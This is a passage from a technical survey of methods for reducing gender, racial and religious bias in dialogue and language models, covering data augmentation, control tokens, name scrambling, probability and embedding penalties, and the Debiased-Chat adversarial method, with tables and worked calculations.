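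Thakur and colleagues tried a cheaper variant that replaces gendered words with neutral phrases, so "he" becomes "he or she". They used BERT, a model that fills in missing words and isn't a dialogue model, to find the passages where it favoured one gender most strongly. They then edited as few as ten of these and fine-tuned BERT on them. Their abstract says that ten examples significantly reduce the tendency to favour a gender, but the results are mixed:

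| Training | Stereotype score, StereoSet (50 is ideal) | Stereotype score, CrowS-Pairs (50 is ideal) | Language score (100 is ideal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | 60.3 | 57.3 | 84.2 |
| 10 examples, "he or she" | 59.4 | 54.6 | 80.3 |
| 100 examples, "he or she" | 58.0 | 54.5 | 78.7 |
| 10 examples, "they" | 60.3 | 55.5 | 84.0 |

The stereotype scores are the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a stereotypical option to an anti-stereotypical one. The language score is how often it prefers a meaningful word to a meaningless one. On StereoSet, ten examples removed less than a tenth of the stereotype score's excess over 50, and the model became noticeably worse at language. Replacing "he" with "they" did less harm but did not change the StereoSet score. The method's main attraction is that a person can check ten examples by hand, but these results are weak evidence that ten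 are enough.

### Balancing personas and writing new dialogues

Dinan and colleagues paid people to swap genders by hand, to avoid the errors of automatic swapping. For each gendered persona in LIGHT, a worker wrote a version of the opposite gender, such as a queen to match a king. The workers also swapped the genders of the other people in the text, so a woman described in relation to her father became a man described in relation to his mother.

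This makes the numbers more equal, but the original female personas stay in the dataset unchanged. The researchers therefore also asked workers to write new characters. They showed them examples, such as a woman who is passionate about exploring the world, and asked for "strong and diverse descriptions" without stereotypes. The workers still wrote three times as many male characters as female ones. The researchers say they left out the male characters because including them would have made the imbalance worse.

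The paper gives the number of added characters as 2,629, but the counts in its table add up to 2,979. By those counts, the enlarged set has 646 female and 608 male characters, with 2,215 references to women and 2,543 to men. Nearly three quarters of the characters still have no stated gender.

Personas affect the model only through dialogue, so the researchers then had workers play the new characters. They chose more female characters than male ones and asked the workers to assume that men and women were equals in this world. That assumption is easier to make in a fantasy kingdom than in conversations about real life. The workers produced 507 new dialogues with 6,658 utterances, about 6 per cent the size of the original dataset.

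Human writing avoids the ungrammatical sentences that swapping words can produce, and it can add situations that no swap would create. But it is slow and expensive, and the writers bring their own stereotypes, as the three-to-one ratio shows. Developers of current chat models face a similar problem when they pay people to choose between pairs of replies.

A developer can also leave the training data alone and change the persona given to the model when it is used. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Dialogue Generation* (Lau, 2021) describes an experiment in which Sheng and colleagues asked the chatbot Blender for the name of a person in some occupation. A reply counted as a success if it didn't assume the person's gender. Blender succeeded 29 per cent of the time without a persona, 79 per cent with a male persona and 92 per cent with a transgender one. The large gain from the male persona suggests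 that much of the effect came from having any persona at all, rather than from having a marginalised one.

### Labelling replies with control tokens

Control tokens are labels that the developer adds to the model's input. Dinan and colleagues sorted the replies in LIGHT into four classes by the gendered words in them. Lau gives examples of the same four classes from another dataset:

| Class | Example | Share of LIGHT test replies |
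|---|---|---|
| No gendered words | "Doing good.. how about you?" | 60.7% |
| Male words only | "Thats a sweet man, I hope you acknowledged his kind gesture." | 27.2% |
| Female words only | "Where has she gone?" | 7.6% |
| Both | "Nice, must have been shopping with his wife." | 4.6% |

During training, each conversation history ends with a token for the class of the reply that follows. The model learns to associate each token with that kind of reply. When the chatbot is in use, the developer always adds the token for the preferred class, such as replies with no gendered words.

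Control tokens don't change the words of any dialogue, and they don't change the loss formula either. The model simply has one more token of context. The effect is easiest to see by splitting up the probability of a reply:

p(reply | history) = sum over the classes of p(class | history) × p(reply | history, class)

A model trained without labels learns the whole left-hand side, including that male-only replies are more than three times as common as female-only ones. With labels, it learns only the last factor, and the developer chooses the class, which replaces the first factor. The imbalance is still in the data, but it no longer determines which kind of reply the model gives.

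The method controls only what the labels describe. "I regularly clean and cook dinner", a line from a girl's persona in LIGHT, has no gendered words and would count as neutral. Lau objects that labels for gendered words aren't designed to reduce stereotypes, and proposes twelve classes that also record whether a reply is stereotyped, anti-stereotyped or neither. Counting words isn't enough to assign these classes, so someone has to judge which replies are stereotyped.

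### Results on LIGHT

Dinan and colleagues trained one model with swapped copies, one with the new human-written data, one with control tokens and one with all three. The 2019 version of their paper gives the full figures. F1 measures how many words a reply shares with the human one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training | Male share of gendered words where the human reply had only female ones | Male share where the human reply had none | F1 |
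|---|---|---|---|
| Original LIGHT | 78.0% | 88.4% | 11.42 |
| Swapped copies | 56.2% | 71.0% | 11.62 |
| New dialogues | 72.1% | 82.4% | 10.44 |
| Control tokens | 2.7% | 68.8% | 11.38 |
| All three | 7.1% | 64.2% | 11.99 |

The combined model had the best F1, and the researchers consider it the best overall. The new dialogues alone lowered F1 by about a point and had only a small effect on the male share, although the researchers write that each method improved on the original. The new dialogues added only 6 per cent more data, so a large effect would have been surprising.

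The results for control tokens in this test look better than they should because the researchers gave the model the token for the class of the human reply, which indicated in advance whether to use male or female words. A chatbot in use has no human reply to consult, so using the same token every time is a fairer test. With the token for no gendered words, the combined model kept gendered words below 0.25 per cent of its output, and its F1 was 11.61, slightly above the original model's. The few gendered words left were often male, but there were so few that this hardly matters.

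Swapped copies also made the model use fewer gendered words. Where the human replies had only female gendered words, these made up 4.0 per cent of the text. Gendered words made up 2.4 per cent of the original model's text and 1.2 per cent of the text from the model trained with swapped copies. The way these models choose words may explain the drop. If the original model gives "king" a probability of 0.3 and "friend" 0.2, and training with swapped copies splits the 0.3 evenly between "king" and "queen", then "friend" becomes the most probable word. A program that looks for the most probable reply will tend to choose it. If this explanation is right, the model appears fairer partly because it avoids gendered words.

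The researchers also ran an offensiveness classifier, which flagged 14.25 per cent of the original model's replies, 10.37 per cent of the combined model's and 13.0 per cent of the human ones. They didn't report figures for the separate methods, so it isn't clear which one lowered the rate.

Finally, people compared conversations with the original model and with the combined model, which was set to use no gendered words. They found the two about equally engaging, and the speaker's gender significantly harder to guess with the combined model. The researchers asked about gender because this worked better than asking about sexism directly. But avoiding words such as "he", "she", "king" and "queen" will almost inevitably make the speaker's gender harder to guess, even if the model keeps stereotypes such as female characters who talk mainly about cleaning.

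### What the reproduction confirmed

Eaton and Naghavi trained the same kind of model on the same data in 2022 and found the same main trends. Control tokens, alone or with the other methods, again gave close control over gendered words. When the human reply contained only female gendered words, male words made up 4.7 per cent of the model's gendered words with control tokens alone and 2.0 per cent with all three methods.

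The second team didn't reproduce the finding that the model exaggerates the bias in its data. Their model trained on plain LIGHT had a male share of only 42 per cent in those conversations, compared with 78 per cent in the first study. The share was 45 per cent where the human reply had no gendered words. They suggest that the two teams may have stopped training at different points or used different word lists.

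In the first study, CDA moved the male share towards 50 per cent. In the reproduction, the share was already below 50 per cent, and CDA pushed it further away, from 45 to 38 per cent where the human reply had no gendered words. Unlike in the first study, CDA also hardly reduced the number of gendered words, so that effect may depend on training details. A developer who applies CDA because the dataset is biased, without first testing the model, could make the balance worse.

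Eaton and Naghavi also tested the swapped copies and control tokens without the human-written data. Compared with using all three methods, F1 fell from 15.56 to 15.31, and the gender measures changed by no more than about two percentage points. For this dataset, most of the benefit came from the two methods that need no new writing.

They then tried a cheap substitute for human writers. They had the model reply to its own training conversations and, when its reply was gender-neutral, used it in place of the human one nine times out of ten. When the human reply had no gendered words, a model trained on this mixture used male and female words almost equally (49.7 per cent male), with a similar F1. They warn that repeating the process could make the dialogue less coherent. Their study didn't retest offensiveness or ask people to rate the conversations, so the evidence for those two results still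 comes from the original paper.

### Scrambling names

Names don't come in natural pairs (there is no reason to match Danielle with Josh rather than James), so Smith and Williams (2021), in *Hi, my name is Martha*, replaced names at random. They had two copies of BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters, talk to each other. The first copy always opened with a line such as "Hi! My name is Martha."

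Conversations had more words like "mall" and "fashion" after a woman's name, and more like "finance" and "poker" after a man's. They also showed racial bias. When the second copy commented on the name, 96 per cent of its uses of the phrase "real name" came after names associated with Black people.

To debias the model, Smith and Williams took conversations like these, replaced the first speaker's name with a random one and fine-tuned BlenderBot on the result. They measured bias with a classifier that guesses gender from each line of a conversation. If the name had no influence, the classifier would be right half the time, so the score is its accuracy minus 50 percentage points. They also tested openings that state the gender with a noun, such as "woman", instead of a name:

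| Version of BlenderBot | Bias with names | Bias with gendered nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.40 | 2.92 |
| Fine-tuned without scrambling | 1.10 | 2.47 |
| Fine-tuned with scrambled names | 0.15 | 2.32 |
| Control tokens for over-used words | 0.12 | 1.75 |

Scrambling removed almost all of the measured bias linked to names. With nouns, the score fell from 2.92 to 2.32, but fine-tuning without scrambling also lowered it to 2.47, so scrambling contributed little. The model had learned to ignore names but not nouns such as "woman". A loss penalty tested in the same study did better with nouns.

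The 0.12 for control tokens overstates their success, because it averages a bias of 0.50 in the first speaker's lines with −0.20 in the second's. These tokens also increased the overall difference in word use between conversations with men's and women's names, while scrambling cut it by about two thirds. Smith and Williams suggest that control tokens are a less direct method, since the model has to learn which features of a conversation the label refers to.

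Although the researchers scrambled a list of names sorted only by gender, scrambling also reduced differences in word use between eight groups of names, divided by both gender and race, by about 70 per cent. They recommend the method for systems that should treat all names alike, such as those that schedule meetings. They acknowledge that some people may expect a chatbot to respond to their identity, and may feel erased if it doesn't.

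## Penalising word probabilities and word representations

Some bias penalties compare the probabilities that the model assigns to paired target terms such as "man" and "woman", while others compare its representations of words, such as embeddings. Researchers introduced both kinds in 2019, in models that continued news and encyclopaedia text, and later adapted them to dialogue.

### The first penalties

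Bordia and Bowman (2019), in *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models*, penalised representations. They trained a three-layer LSTM, a type of network older than the transformers behind today's chat models, on three collections of text. Subtracting the embedding of "woman" from that of "man" gives a direction that roughly captures gender, and other pairs give similar directions. Bordia and Bowman extracted the main directions among these differences and penalised supposedly neutral words for leaning along them:

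penalty = λ × sum over neutral words of (part of the embedding along the gender directions)²

If the embedding of "doctor" leans towards "man", the penalty rises, and training can lower it by removing the lean.

They then had each model generate roughly a million words and checked which words appeared near male or female words. The table shows how much of a word's gender lean in the training text carried over into the model's own text, where 0 means none and 1 means all.

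| Penalty weight λ | Penn Treebank | WikiText-2 | CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.20 | not reported |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| 1.0 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

The best weight cut the carry-over by 22 to 36 per cent, but most of that reduction disappeared at higher weights. The best weight for the CNN/Daily Mail articles was fifty times the best weight for the other two collections. Bordia and Bowman give only one figure for each weight, so some of the variation between weights may be noise.

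Qian, Muaz and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models with a Gender-Equalizing Loss Function*, penalised the model's predictions instead. At every position in the text, their penalty grows with the gap between the probabilities of paired words, averaged over 223 pairs. They trained a two-layer LSTM on about 8 million words from the Daily Mail and compared their penalty, the origin of language model debiasing (LMD), with Bordia and Bowman's and with CDA. Zero is ideal in every column:

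| Training | Neutral words near male or female words in generated text | "man" or "woman" after an occupation | Occupation after "he" or "she" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.531 | 1.447 | 97.8 |
| Bordia and Bowman's penalty | 0.381 | 1.861 | 108.7 |
| CDA | 0.208 | 0.703 | 56.8 |
| LMD, weight 0.01 | 0.492 | 0.111 | 9.3 |
| LMD, weight 1 | 0.218 | 0.000 | 1.0 |
| LMD, weight 0.5, with CDA | 0.205 | 0.000 | 0.15 |

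The paper's formula defines the last column as an average log ratio, but 97.8 would then mean that the probabilities differ by an implausibly large factor of more than 10⁴², so only the relative changes are usable.

Qian and colleagues conclude that debiasing the dataset alone is unreliable, because CDA left about half of the occupation bias in place. However, the middle column measures almost exactly what LMD minimises, so LMD's near-zero score there is unsurprising. The generated text is a more independent test, and CDA and LMD did about equally well on it. Combining the two gave the lowest bias on every measure.

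### How LMD works

Barikeri and colleagues adapted LMD to the 117-million-parameter DialoGPT in 2021:

LMD = average over pairs of |ln(p(term 1) / p(term 2))|

Barikeri and colleagues apply the penalty only where a listed target term occurs in the training text, and average only over the pairs that contain this term.

Suppose a training dialogue contains "The engineer is a very kind man". When predicting the last word, the model gives "woman" a probability of 0.002 and "man" 0.006. The penalty is |ln(0.002 / 0.006)| = |ln(1/3)|, or about 1.10.

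A model computes these probabilities by exponentiating each word's raw score and dividing by the total for the whole vocabulary. The total is the same for both words, so it cancels, and the log ratio is the difference between their scores. The penalty therefore pushes up the score of "woman" and pushes down the score of "man" with equal force, and it doesn't act directly on any other word. If the two scores move by equal amounts, they meet when each word has a probability of about 0.0035. Qian and colleagues wanted a penalty that brings the probabilities of "congressman" and "congresswoman" closer together without changing how often the model mentions politicians rather than actors.

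The ordinary loss pushes the other way, because the human wrote "man". In the same units, it pushes the score of "man" up by 1 − 0.006 = 0.994, and the penalty pushes it down by the penalty weight, so with equal weights the two almost cancel. Because the penalty is an absolute value, its push stays the same size until the gap closes.

LMD doesn't act directly on the words the model generates after a target term. In "everyone knows jews are greedy", it applies at the word "jews", so a model could satisfy it perfectly and still complete the phrase with "greedy".

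### When equal probability is wrong

Sometimes the context determines the gender. After "My sister is a very kind", a good model might give "woman" a probability of 0.2 and "man" 0.002. These probabilities are reasonable, but the penalty is |ln(100)|, about 4.61, which is more than four times the penalty for the stereotype in the engineer example.

This is most serious for the original version, which applies at every position. Qian and colleagues suggest, as future work, a context-aware penalty that would leave unbiased uses of gendered words alone. They also point out that methods based on word pairs don't properly handle words such as "pregnant", which have a gender association but no counterpart.

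Restricting the penalty to positions with a target term reduces the number of such errors, but the term pairs can create new ones. Barikeri and colleagues pair "christian" with both "muslim" and "islamic". At the end of "he is a christian", LMD would raise the probability of "islamic", although "he is a islamic" is ungrammatical.

### More than two groups

A log ratio compares two words. For several groups, Zhao and colleagues (2024) take the probabilities of the matching target terms, such as "Christian", "Buddhist", "Hindu" and "Jew", and measure how far they are from equal. Their measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the model's distribution P and the uniform distribution U:

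JSD(P, U) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(U, M), where M is the average of P and U

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(P, M), is the sum of P × ln(P / M) over the terms. It is zero when the distributions P and M are the same.

For example, suppose the four probabilities are 0.006, 0.001, 0.001 and 0.002. Rescaled to add up to 1, they are 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, and U is 0.25 for each. The average M is 0.425, 0.175, 0.175 and 0.225. Both KL terms come to about 0.07, so the penalty is also about 0.07.

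The new formula also changes the strength of the penalty. In the engineer example, the rescaled probabilities are 0.25 and 0.75, and the divergence is 0.034. The pairwise LMD penalty for the same imbalance was 1.10, about 32 times as much. The divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69, and its gradient shrinks as the probabilities approach equality. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless searched the same penalty weights as Barikeri and colleagues, so equal weights in the two studies don't mean equally strong debiasing.

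Equalising two groups can leave others out, which is the reason for including more. In the same 2024 experiments on the 117-million-parameter DialoGPT, pairwise LMD raised the measured bias when the test included groups missing from training.

### Penalties on representations

Attribute distance debiasing (ADD) and the hard debiasing loss (HD) apply where an attribute term such as "nurse" occurs. Word embedding regularisation (WER) doesn't depend on the text at all. At every training step it penalises the distance between the embeddings of all listed pairs. The formulas are:

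ADD = sum over pairs of |cos(term 1, attribute) − cos(term 2, attribute)|

HD = sum over group directions of |attribute · direction|

WER = sum over pairs of ‖embedding of word 1 − embedding of word 2‖

Cosine similarity (cos) is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The dot in HD multiplies the matching numbers in two vectors and adds the results, which gives how far the attribute's vector extends along a direction. Like Bordia and Bowman, Barikeri and colleagues find the directions from the differences between paired target terms.

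Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the difference. Let "man" be (1, 1), "woman" (−1, 1) and "nurse" (−0.6, 0.8):

| Penalty | Calculation | Value | Simplest way for training to lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADD | \|0.99 − 0.14\| | 0.85 | Move "nurse" to (0, 0.8), equally similar to both |
| HD | (−0.6, 0.8) · (1, 0), without the sign | 0.60 | Move "nurse" to (0, 0.8), with no gender lean |
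| WER | distance from (1, 1) to (−1, 1) | 2.00 | Move "man" and "woman" to the same point |

ADD and HD change the vector that the network computes for the attribute term after reading it in context, and they can leave "man" and "woman" distinct. Using this vector limits what they can correct. A model like DialoGPT uses its final vector at "nurse" to score the next word, so if ADD and HD act on that vector, as they appear to, they mainly make "man" and "woman" equally likely right after "nurse". In "jews are greedy", they act after the model has read "greedy", so, like LMD, they don't directly lower the probability of that word after "jews are", although changes to shared parameters may do so indirectly.

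WER has a simpler effect. If "he" and "she" get identical embeddings, the network receives the same input for both, so it must give the same reply to two messages that differ only in that word. Liu and colleagues came close to this result in 2020 with a weight of 0.5. But if "wife" and "husband" also get identical embeddings, the model can't distinguish "my wife is expecting" from "my husband is expecting". Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the replies to both groups become alike, which may make them less diverse.

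LMD can also make the embeddings of paired words nearly identical. A next word's score depends on the context vector and the word's output embedding, so two words generally have equal probabilities in every context only if their output embeddings match. Qian and colleagues applied their penalty at every position. If their network used the same embeddings for input and output, the input embeddings of "he" and "she" would also have become nearly identical. That would explain why the choice of pronoun almost stopped affecting the predicted occupation, which the penalty didn't target.

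### Choosing the penalty weight

Barikeri and colleagues searched weights of 0.001 and 0.01 for the ordinary loss, and 10, 50 and 100 for the penalty. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *CHBias*, applied LMD, ADD and HD to two Chinese dialogue models with 104 and 300 million parameters. They searched the same penalty weights but left the ordinary loss at full weight. In the engineer example, the ordinary loss is −ln(0.006), or 5.12, which gives these totals for LMD:

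| Setting | Ordinary weight | Penalty weight | Weighted ordinary loss | Weighted penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1 | 1 | 5.12 | 1.10 |
| CHBias, lowest | 1 | 10 | 5.12 | 11.0 |
| CHBias, highest | 1 | 100 | 5.12 | 109.9 |
| RedditBias, lowest ratio | 0.01 | 10 | 0.051 | 11.0 |
| RedditBias, highest ratio | 0.001 | 100 | 0.005 | 109.9 |

How hard each term pushes on the word scores is easier to interpret than these totals. With equal weights, the ordinary loss and the penalty push the score of "man" about equally hard in opposite directions. The penalty pushes about ten times as hard as the ordinary loss at the lowest CHBias setting, and 1,000 to 100,000 times as hard in the RedditBias search.

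Such ratios are far higher than necessary for LMD. Suppose there is a single word pair, and the penalty applies only where one of the two words actually comes next. Once the penalty weight is more than half the ordinary weight, splitting the probability evenly between the two words gives the lowest total loss, even if the next word in the data is always "man". The lowest ratio in the RedditBias search is 2,000 times this threshold, and the lowest in CHBias is 20 times the threshold.

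Giving the ordinary loss a low weight may make sense, because the RedditBias training text consists of stereotyping phrases and the ordinary loss trains the model to imitate them. But a very large penalty weight is probably harmful. The penalty's push doesn't weaken near equality, so updates can keep overshooting it. Adam, the training algorithm in both studies, also scales its steps to the size of recent pushes, which could leave the ordinary loss with little influence even at positions where the penalty doesn't apply.

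This is an inference from the formulas. LMD sharply raised DialoGPT's perplexity on ordinary Reddit text, but Barikeri and colleagues report no run with the ordinary loss at full weight, which would have isolated the cause. They searched over the same weights for ADD and HD and mention no such increase, so the weights can't be the whole explanation. The scale of the penalty also matters. One pair can add at most 2 to ADD, while LMD has no upper limit.

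A sensible penalty weight is the lowest that reduces bias enough, checked on both a bias test and held-out ordinary dialogue. Barikeri and colleagues chose their settings using held-out stereotyping phrases, which can't reveal damage to normal conversation.

Later experiments suggest that too little ordinary loss and too strong a restraint on forgetting can both be harmful. In *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions*, Shrestha and Srinivasan (2025) fine-tuned BERT-large (about 340 million parameters) with a bias penalty alone, and its loss on other text rose by more than half. Adding the ordinary loss at a tenth of the penalty's weight cut that increase to 21–28 per cent and slightly improved the bias reduction, from 60 to 65 per cent. In *Diagnosing the Performance Trade-off in Moral Alignment* (2025), a term meant to limit forgetting in a Llama model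 also kept it from learning the fairness objective.

### Do these penalties remove bias or hide it?

*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) raised the main objection to penalties on representations in the same year that the first penalties appeared. It examined two kinds of debiased embeddings. One research team had removed the gender direction from finished embeddings, and another had changed the training loss to keep neutral words free of it. Both methods had greatly reduced bias, measured by how far words lean along that direction.

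Gonen and Goldberg took the 1,000 words with the strongest lean before debiasing, half male and half female, and had a program sort them into two clusters without telling it about gender. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly leaning words and had it guess the original lean of 4,000 others. Guessing at random would be right half the time:

| Test | Direction removed: before | Direction removed: after | Changed loss: ordinary | Changed loss: debiased |
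|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier is right | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |

The information survives because debiasing changes each word's position relative to "he" and "she" but largely preserves the similarities between other words. "Nurse" may no longer be closer to "she" than to "he", yet it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg argue that the gender direction is a way to measure a word's association with gender but doesn't determine it. A later system, such as one that sorts job applications, could still learn to treat this group of words differently.

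The objection applies most directly to Bordia and Bowman's penalty and to HD, which use the same definition of bias. ADD is also vulnerable, since "nurse" can keep the same neighbours even when it is equally similar to "man" and "woman". WER isn't designed to change "nurse". It removes the difference between listed words, but a name or an unlisted word can still indicate gender and trigger the old associations.

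Bordia and Bowman largely accept the criticism. They write that their debiased models very likely still contain significant bias that their measure does not detect. They penalised only the input embeddings, because also penalising the output embeddings raised perplexity much more, and they note that the rest of the network could still learn bias. The Daily Mail experiment supports this concern, since with their penalty a distance-based measure of embedding bias improved from 0.528 to 0.373, but results on both occupation tests got worse.

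Qian and colleagues reply that their penalty acts on the model's output and doesn't rely on any measure of bias in the embeddings. They add that the embeddings improved anyway, with the distance-based score falling to 0.002 at a weight of 1. This is weak evidence, because they describe the score as equivalent to the lean along the gender direction, the definition of bias that Gonen and Goldberg criticise. They didn't repeat the clustering and classifier tests, which would have been a better reply.

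A stronger defence is that some of the recoverable information is harmless. The most strongly female words in one of Gonen and Goldberg's lists include "bra" and "breastfeeding", which any useful model should connect with women, so the high accuracies they report partly reflect ordinary meaning. This defence is weaker for professions. Removing the gender direction lowered the correlation between a profession's original gender lean and the number of male-leaning words near it only from 0.75 to 0.61, and changing the loss lowered it only from 0.82 to 0.79.

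The layers above the embeddings in a dialogue model can use any pattern that remains, but a classifier's success doesn't prove that they do. Tests of the model's replies should therefore include messages that indicate gender through names or other words that aren't on the penalty's lists.

### Penalties in large language models

Researchers have since applied such penalties to larger models, but with different targets. Shrestha and Srinivasan question whether an even split is always the right goal, and define bias as distance from a distribution that the developer chooses, either 50–50 or the real-world one. Among dental assistants in the United States, for example, the real split is 8 per cent men and 92 per cent women. The researchers argue that real proportions suit uses such as fact-checking and some health applications, where an even split could mislead.

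They tested chat versions of Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters on sentences about 225 occupations. Neither model showed any notable bias when compared with an even split, but both did when compared with labour statistics. A penalty reduced this second bias by 54 and 57 per cent and raised perplexity only slightly.

The finding of no bias relative to an even split may be an artefact. Shrestha and Srinivasan compare the loss of whole sentences, and if they average it over the tokens, as is usual, one gendered word has little effect. In an eight-token sentence, a three-to-one preference for "man" over "woman" would look like a split of about 53 to 47. They also leave out a separate ordinary loss for these models because, they say, sentence loss already reflects language ability. But their penalty depends only on the difference between the male and female sentences, so it wouldn't rise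 if the model became equally bad at both.

Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*, address this limitation of LMD by comparing the model's predictions after the group's name appears. They start from prompts such as "This young woman often appears in a hospital, and her job is as a", and make versions that differ only in the group. The groups to compare come from the model itself. The penalty is the average divergence of the versions' next-word distributions from their mean. It covers the whole vocabulary, so it acts directly on "nurse" and "doctor" without a list of attribute terms.

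In Llama 2, this lowered the gender stereotype score on StereoSet from 70.6 to 55.5 and the race score from 63.0 to 53.2, where 50 is ideal. CDA lowered the gender score to 64.0 but raised the race score to 67.2. The average score on language-understanding tasks hardly changed, but these tasks don't involve conversation.

Other results are less encouraging. Lan and colleagues debiased BERT only for gender and race, and it became more biased on age, with its score rising from 55.2 to 63.2. Before debiasing, Llama 2 continued one sentence about a Black man with a police killing. Afterwards, it continued the sentence with a serious accident and a coma, in worse grammar. Lan and colleagues count this as progress because the text no longer blames an outside attacker, but the new continuation is hardly neutral. They also acknowledge that their method can't separate harmful stereotypes from harmless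 knowledge, such as that Christians are more likely than people of other religions to be in a church.

One response to this problem is to debias the model only when necessary. In *Acmite*, Lan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) train a small add-on to reduce the statistical dependence between a model's output and stereotype concepts. The add-on switches on only when the input resembles those concepts, and otherwise the original model answers. They report less gender bias in three large models and competitive performance on unrelated tasks. The method depends on how well it recognises stereotypes, since a sentence about someone's sister could switch the add-on on by mistake.

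*Fairness Mediator* (2025) describes a method that needs no training penalty. A separate classifier detects group associations in the model's internal activity, and the method adjusts that activity until the classifier gives every group the same probability. This uniform target is the same as in many-group LMD. Because the method acts on associations that a classifier can recover, it comes closer to answering Gonen and Goldberg's objection, although a different classifier might still find associations that this one misses.

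## Penalising whole responses

A reply can be biased without containing any word that would appear on a list. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, asked a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model how to reach a long-term savings goal, once as a white person and once as a Black person. The first reply included advice to diversify income and clear high-interest debt. The second left out both and suggested workshops run by Black-led churches and nonprofits. No pair of target terms captures this difference. *ConsistencyAI* (2025) found that a user's background can also affect the content of a chat model's answers to factual questions, as well as their style.

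A penalty on whole responses scores the reply or a prediction of it. It requires an automatic judge that can distinguish biased replies from harmless ones. It also requires a training method that works despite the random sampling of words, because sampled words don't change smoothly with the model's parameters.

### Separating gender from bias in Debiased-Chat

Liu and colleagues designed Debiased-Chat in 2020 to keep reasonable gender features, such as "actress", and remove biased ones, such as "jealous". They first train a separate model to split the gender information in a sentence from everything else:

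1. They collect sentences that contain only male or only female gender words. They discard any that are offensive, strongly positive or negative, or contain career or family words. This leaves 288,255 sentences from Twitter and 57,598 from Reddit.
2. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, turns each sentence into two lists of numbers. The first has 200 numbers for the acceptable gender features. The second has 800 for the "semantic features", which means everything else.
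3. Four small classifiers guide the training. Two predict the sentence's gender, one from each list, and two predict its other words. The loss is lowest when only the first list reveals the gender and only the second reveals the content.

The filtered sentences are supposed to be free of bias, so the model should learn to put only acceptable gender information in the first list. Given a biased reply, it should put "she" in the first list and "jealous" in the second. But the filter removes many of the put-downs that the model will later have to sort, so training doesn't guarantee that the model will put them in the right list.

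### The two discriminators and the combined loss

The next stage trains the dialogue model with two more classifiers, called discriminators. For each message about a man or a woman, the dialogue model generates a reply, and the autoencoder splits it into the two lists. Discriminator 1 predicts the gender from the gender features, and discriminator 2 predicts it from the semantic features. The total loss is:

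total = ordinary loss + k₁ × A + k₂ × B

A = −ln(probability that discriminator 1 gives the correct gender)

B = p(male) × ln p(male) + p(female) × ln p(female), using discriminator 2's probabilities

Both weights are 1. A is low when the reply's gender is easy to recognise from acceptable features, and B is low when discriminator 2 gives the two possible genders of the message similar probabilities. If it gives "female" a probability of 0.8, B is −0.50. An even split gives −0.69, so training can lower the loss by 0.19 if it removes the features that revealed the gender. The paper prints B with the opposite sign, which would favour certainty over an even split. This is probably a misprint, because the text describes the even split as the goal.

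If replies about women contain "jealous" more often than replies about men, Discriminator 2 can use the word to tell the two groups of replies apart, and the penalty then pushes the model to even out the difference. Because Discriminator 2 does not measure rudeness, insulting both groups equally would reduce the penalty just as well.

The researchers first train the dialogue model with the ordinary loss alone, then repeat a three-step cycle. They update discriminator 2 twice on fresh replies, so that it keeps up with the changing dialogue model. They then update the dialogue model and discriminator 1 twice on the total loss. Finally, they update the dialogue model once with the ordinary loss on conversations without gender words, to preserve its general ability.

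### Letting gradients pass through sampled words

Training requires calculating how a small change in each parameter would change the loss. Sampling prevents this calculation, because a slight rise in the probability of "jealous" usually leaves the sampled word unchanged and occasionally switches it to another. The Gumbel-Softmax method replaces the sampled word with a weighted mixture of words that changes smoothly with their probabilities.

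Suppose the model gives "kind" a probability of 0.5, "jealous" 0.3 and "late" 0.2. The method adds a random number from a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution, to the logarithm of each probability. Choosing the word with the highest sum is exactly equivalent to ordinary sampling. Instead of choosing, the method divides the sums by a "temperature", exponentiates them and rescales the results to add up to 1:

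| Word | ln(probability) | Random number | Sum | Weight at temperature 1 | Weight at temperature 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kind | −0.69 | 0.20 | −0.49 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| jealous | −1.20 | 1.10 | −0.10 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| late | −1.61 | −0.30 | −1.91 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

The discriminators therefore classify a blend that is mostly "jealous", and the gradient can pass back through the weights to the model's probabilities. A low temperature brings the blend closer to a real word but makes the gradients less stable. Liu and colleagues start the temperature at 1 and lower it in steps to just under 0.3.

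### Results on Twitter and Reddit

The experiment used 2.58 million Twitter exchanges and 500,000 exchanges from a Reddit movie forum. The dialogue model was a three-layer LSTM with, judging by its stated dimensions, roughly 90 million parameters. The researchers compared Debiased-Chat with gender-swapped data (CDA) and with the penalty on paired embeddings (WER), here with a weight of 0.25. The bias scores come from 30,000 parallel message pairs per dataset, and the quality scores from ordinary test conversations. Each pair of figures gives the male messages first:

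| Twitter | Offensive replies (%) | Positive replies (%) | BLEU-1 | BLEU-3 | Distinct-1 (%) | Distinct-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.5 / 22.3 | 12.2 / 4.6 | 7.40 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 2.90 |
| CDA | 30.8 / 32.1 | 3.0 / 2.8 | 7.15 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 1.28 |
| WER | 24.1 / 24.1 | 5.2 / 5.2 | 6.90 | 1.03 | 0.52 | 1.91 |
| Debiased-Chat | 12.8 / 13.3 | 3.3 / 2.9 | 7.65 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 3.46 |

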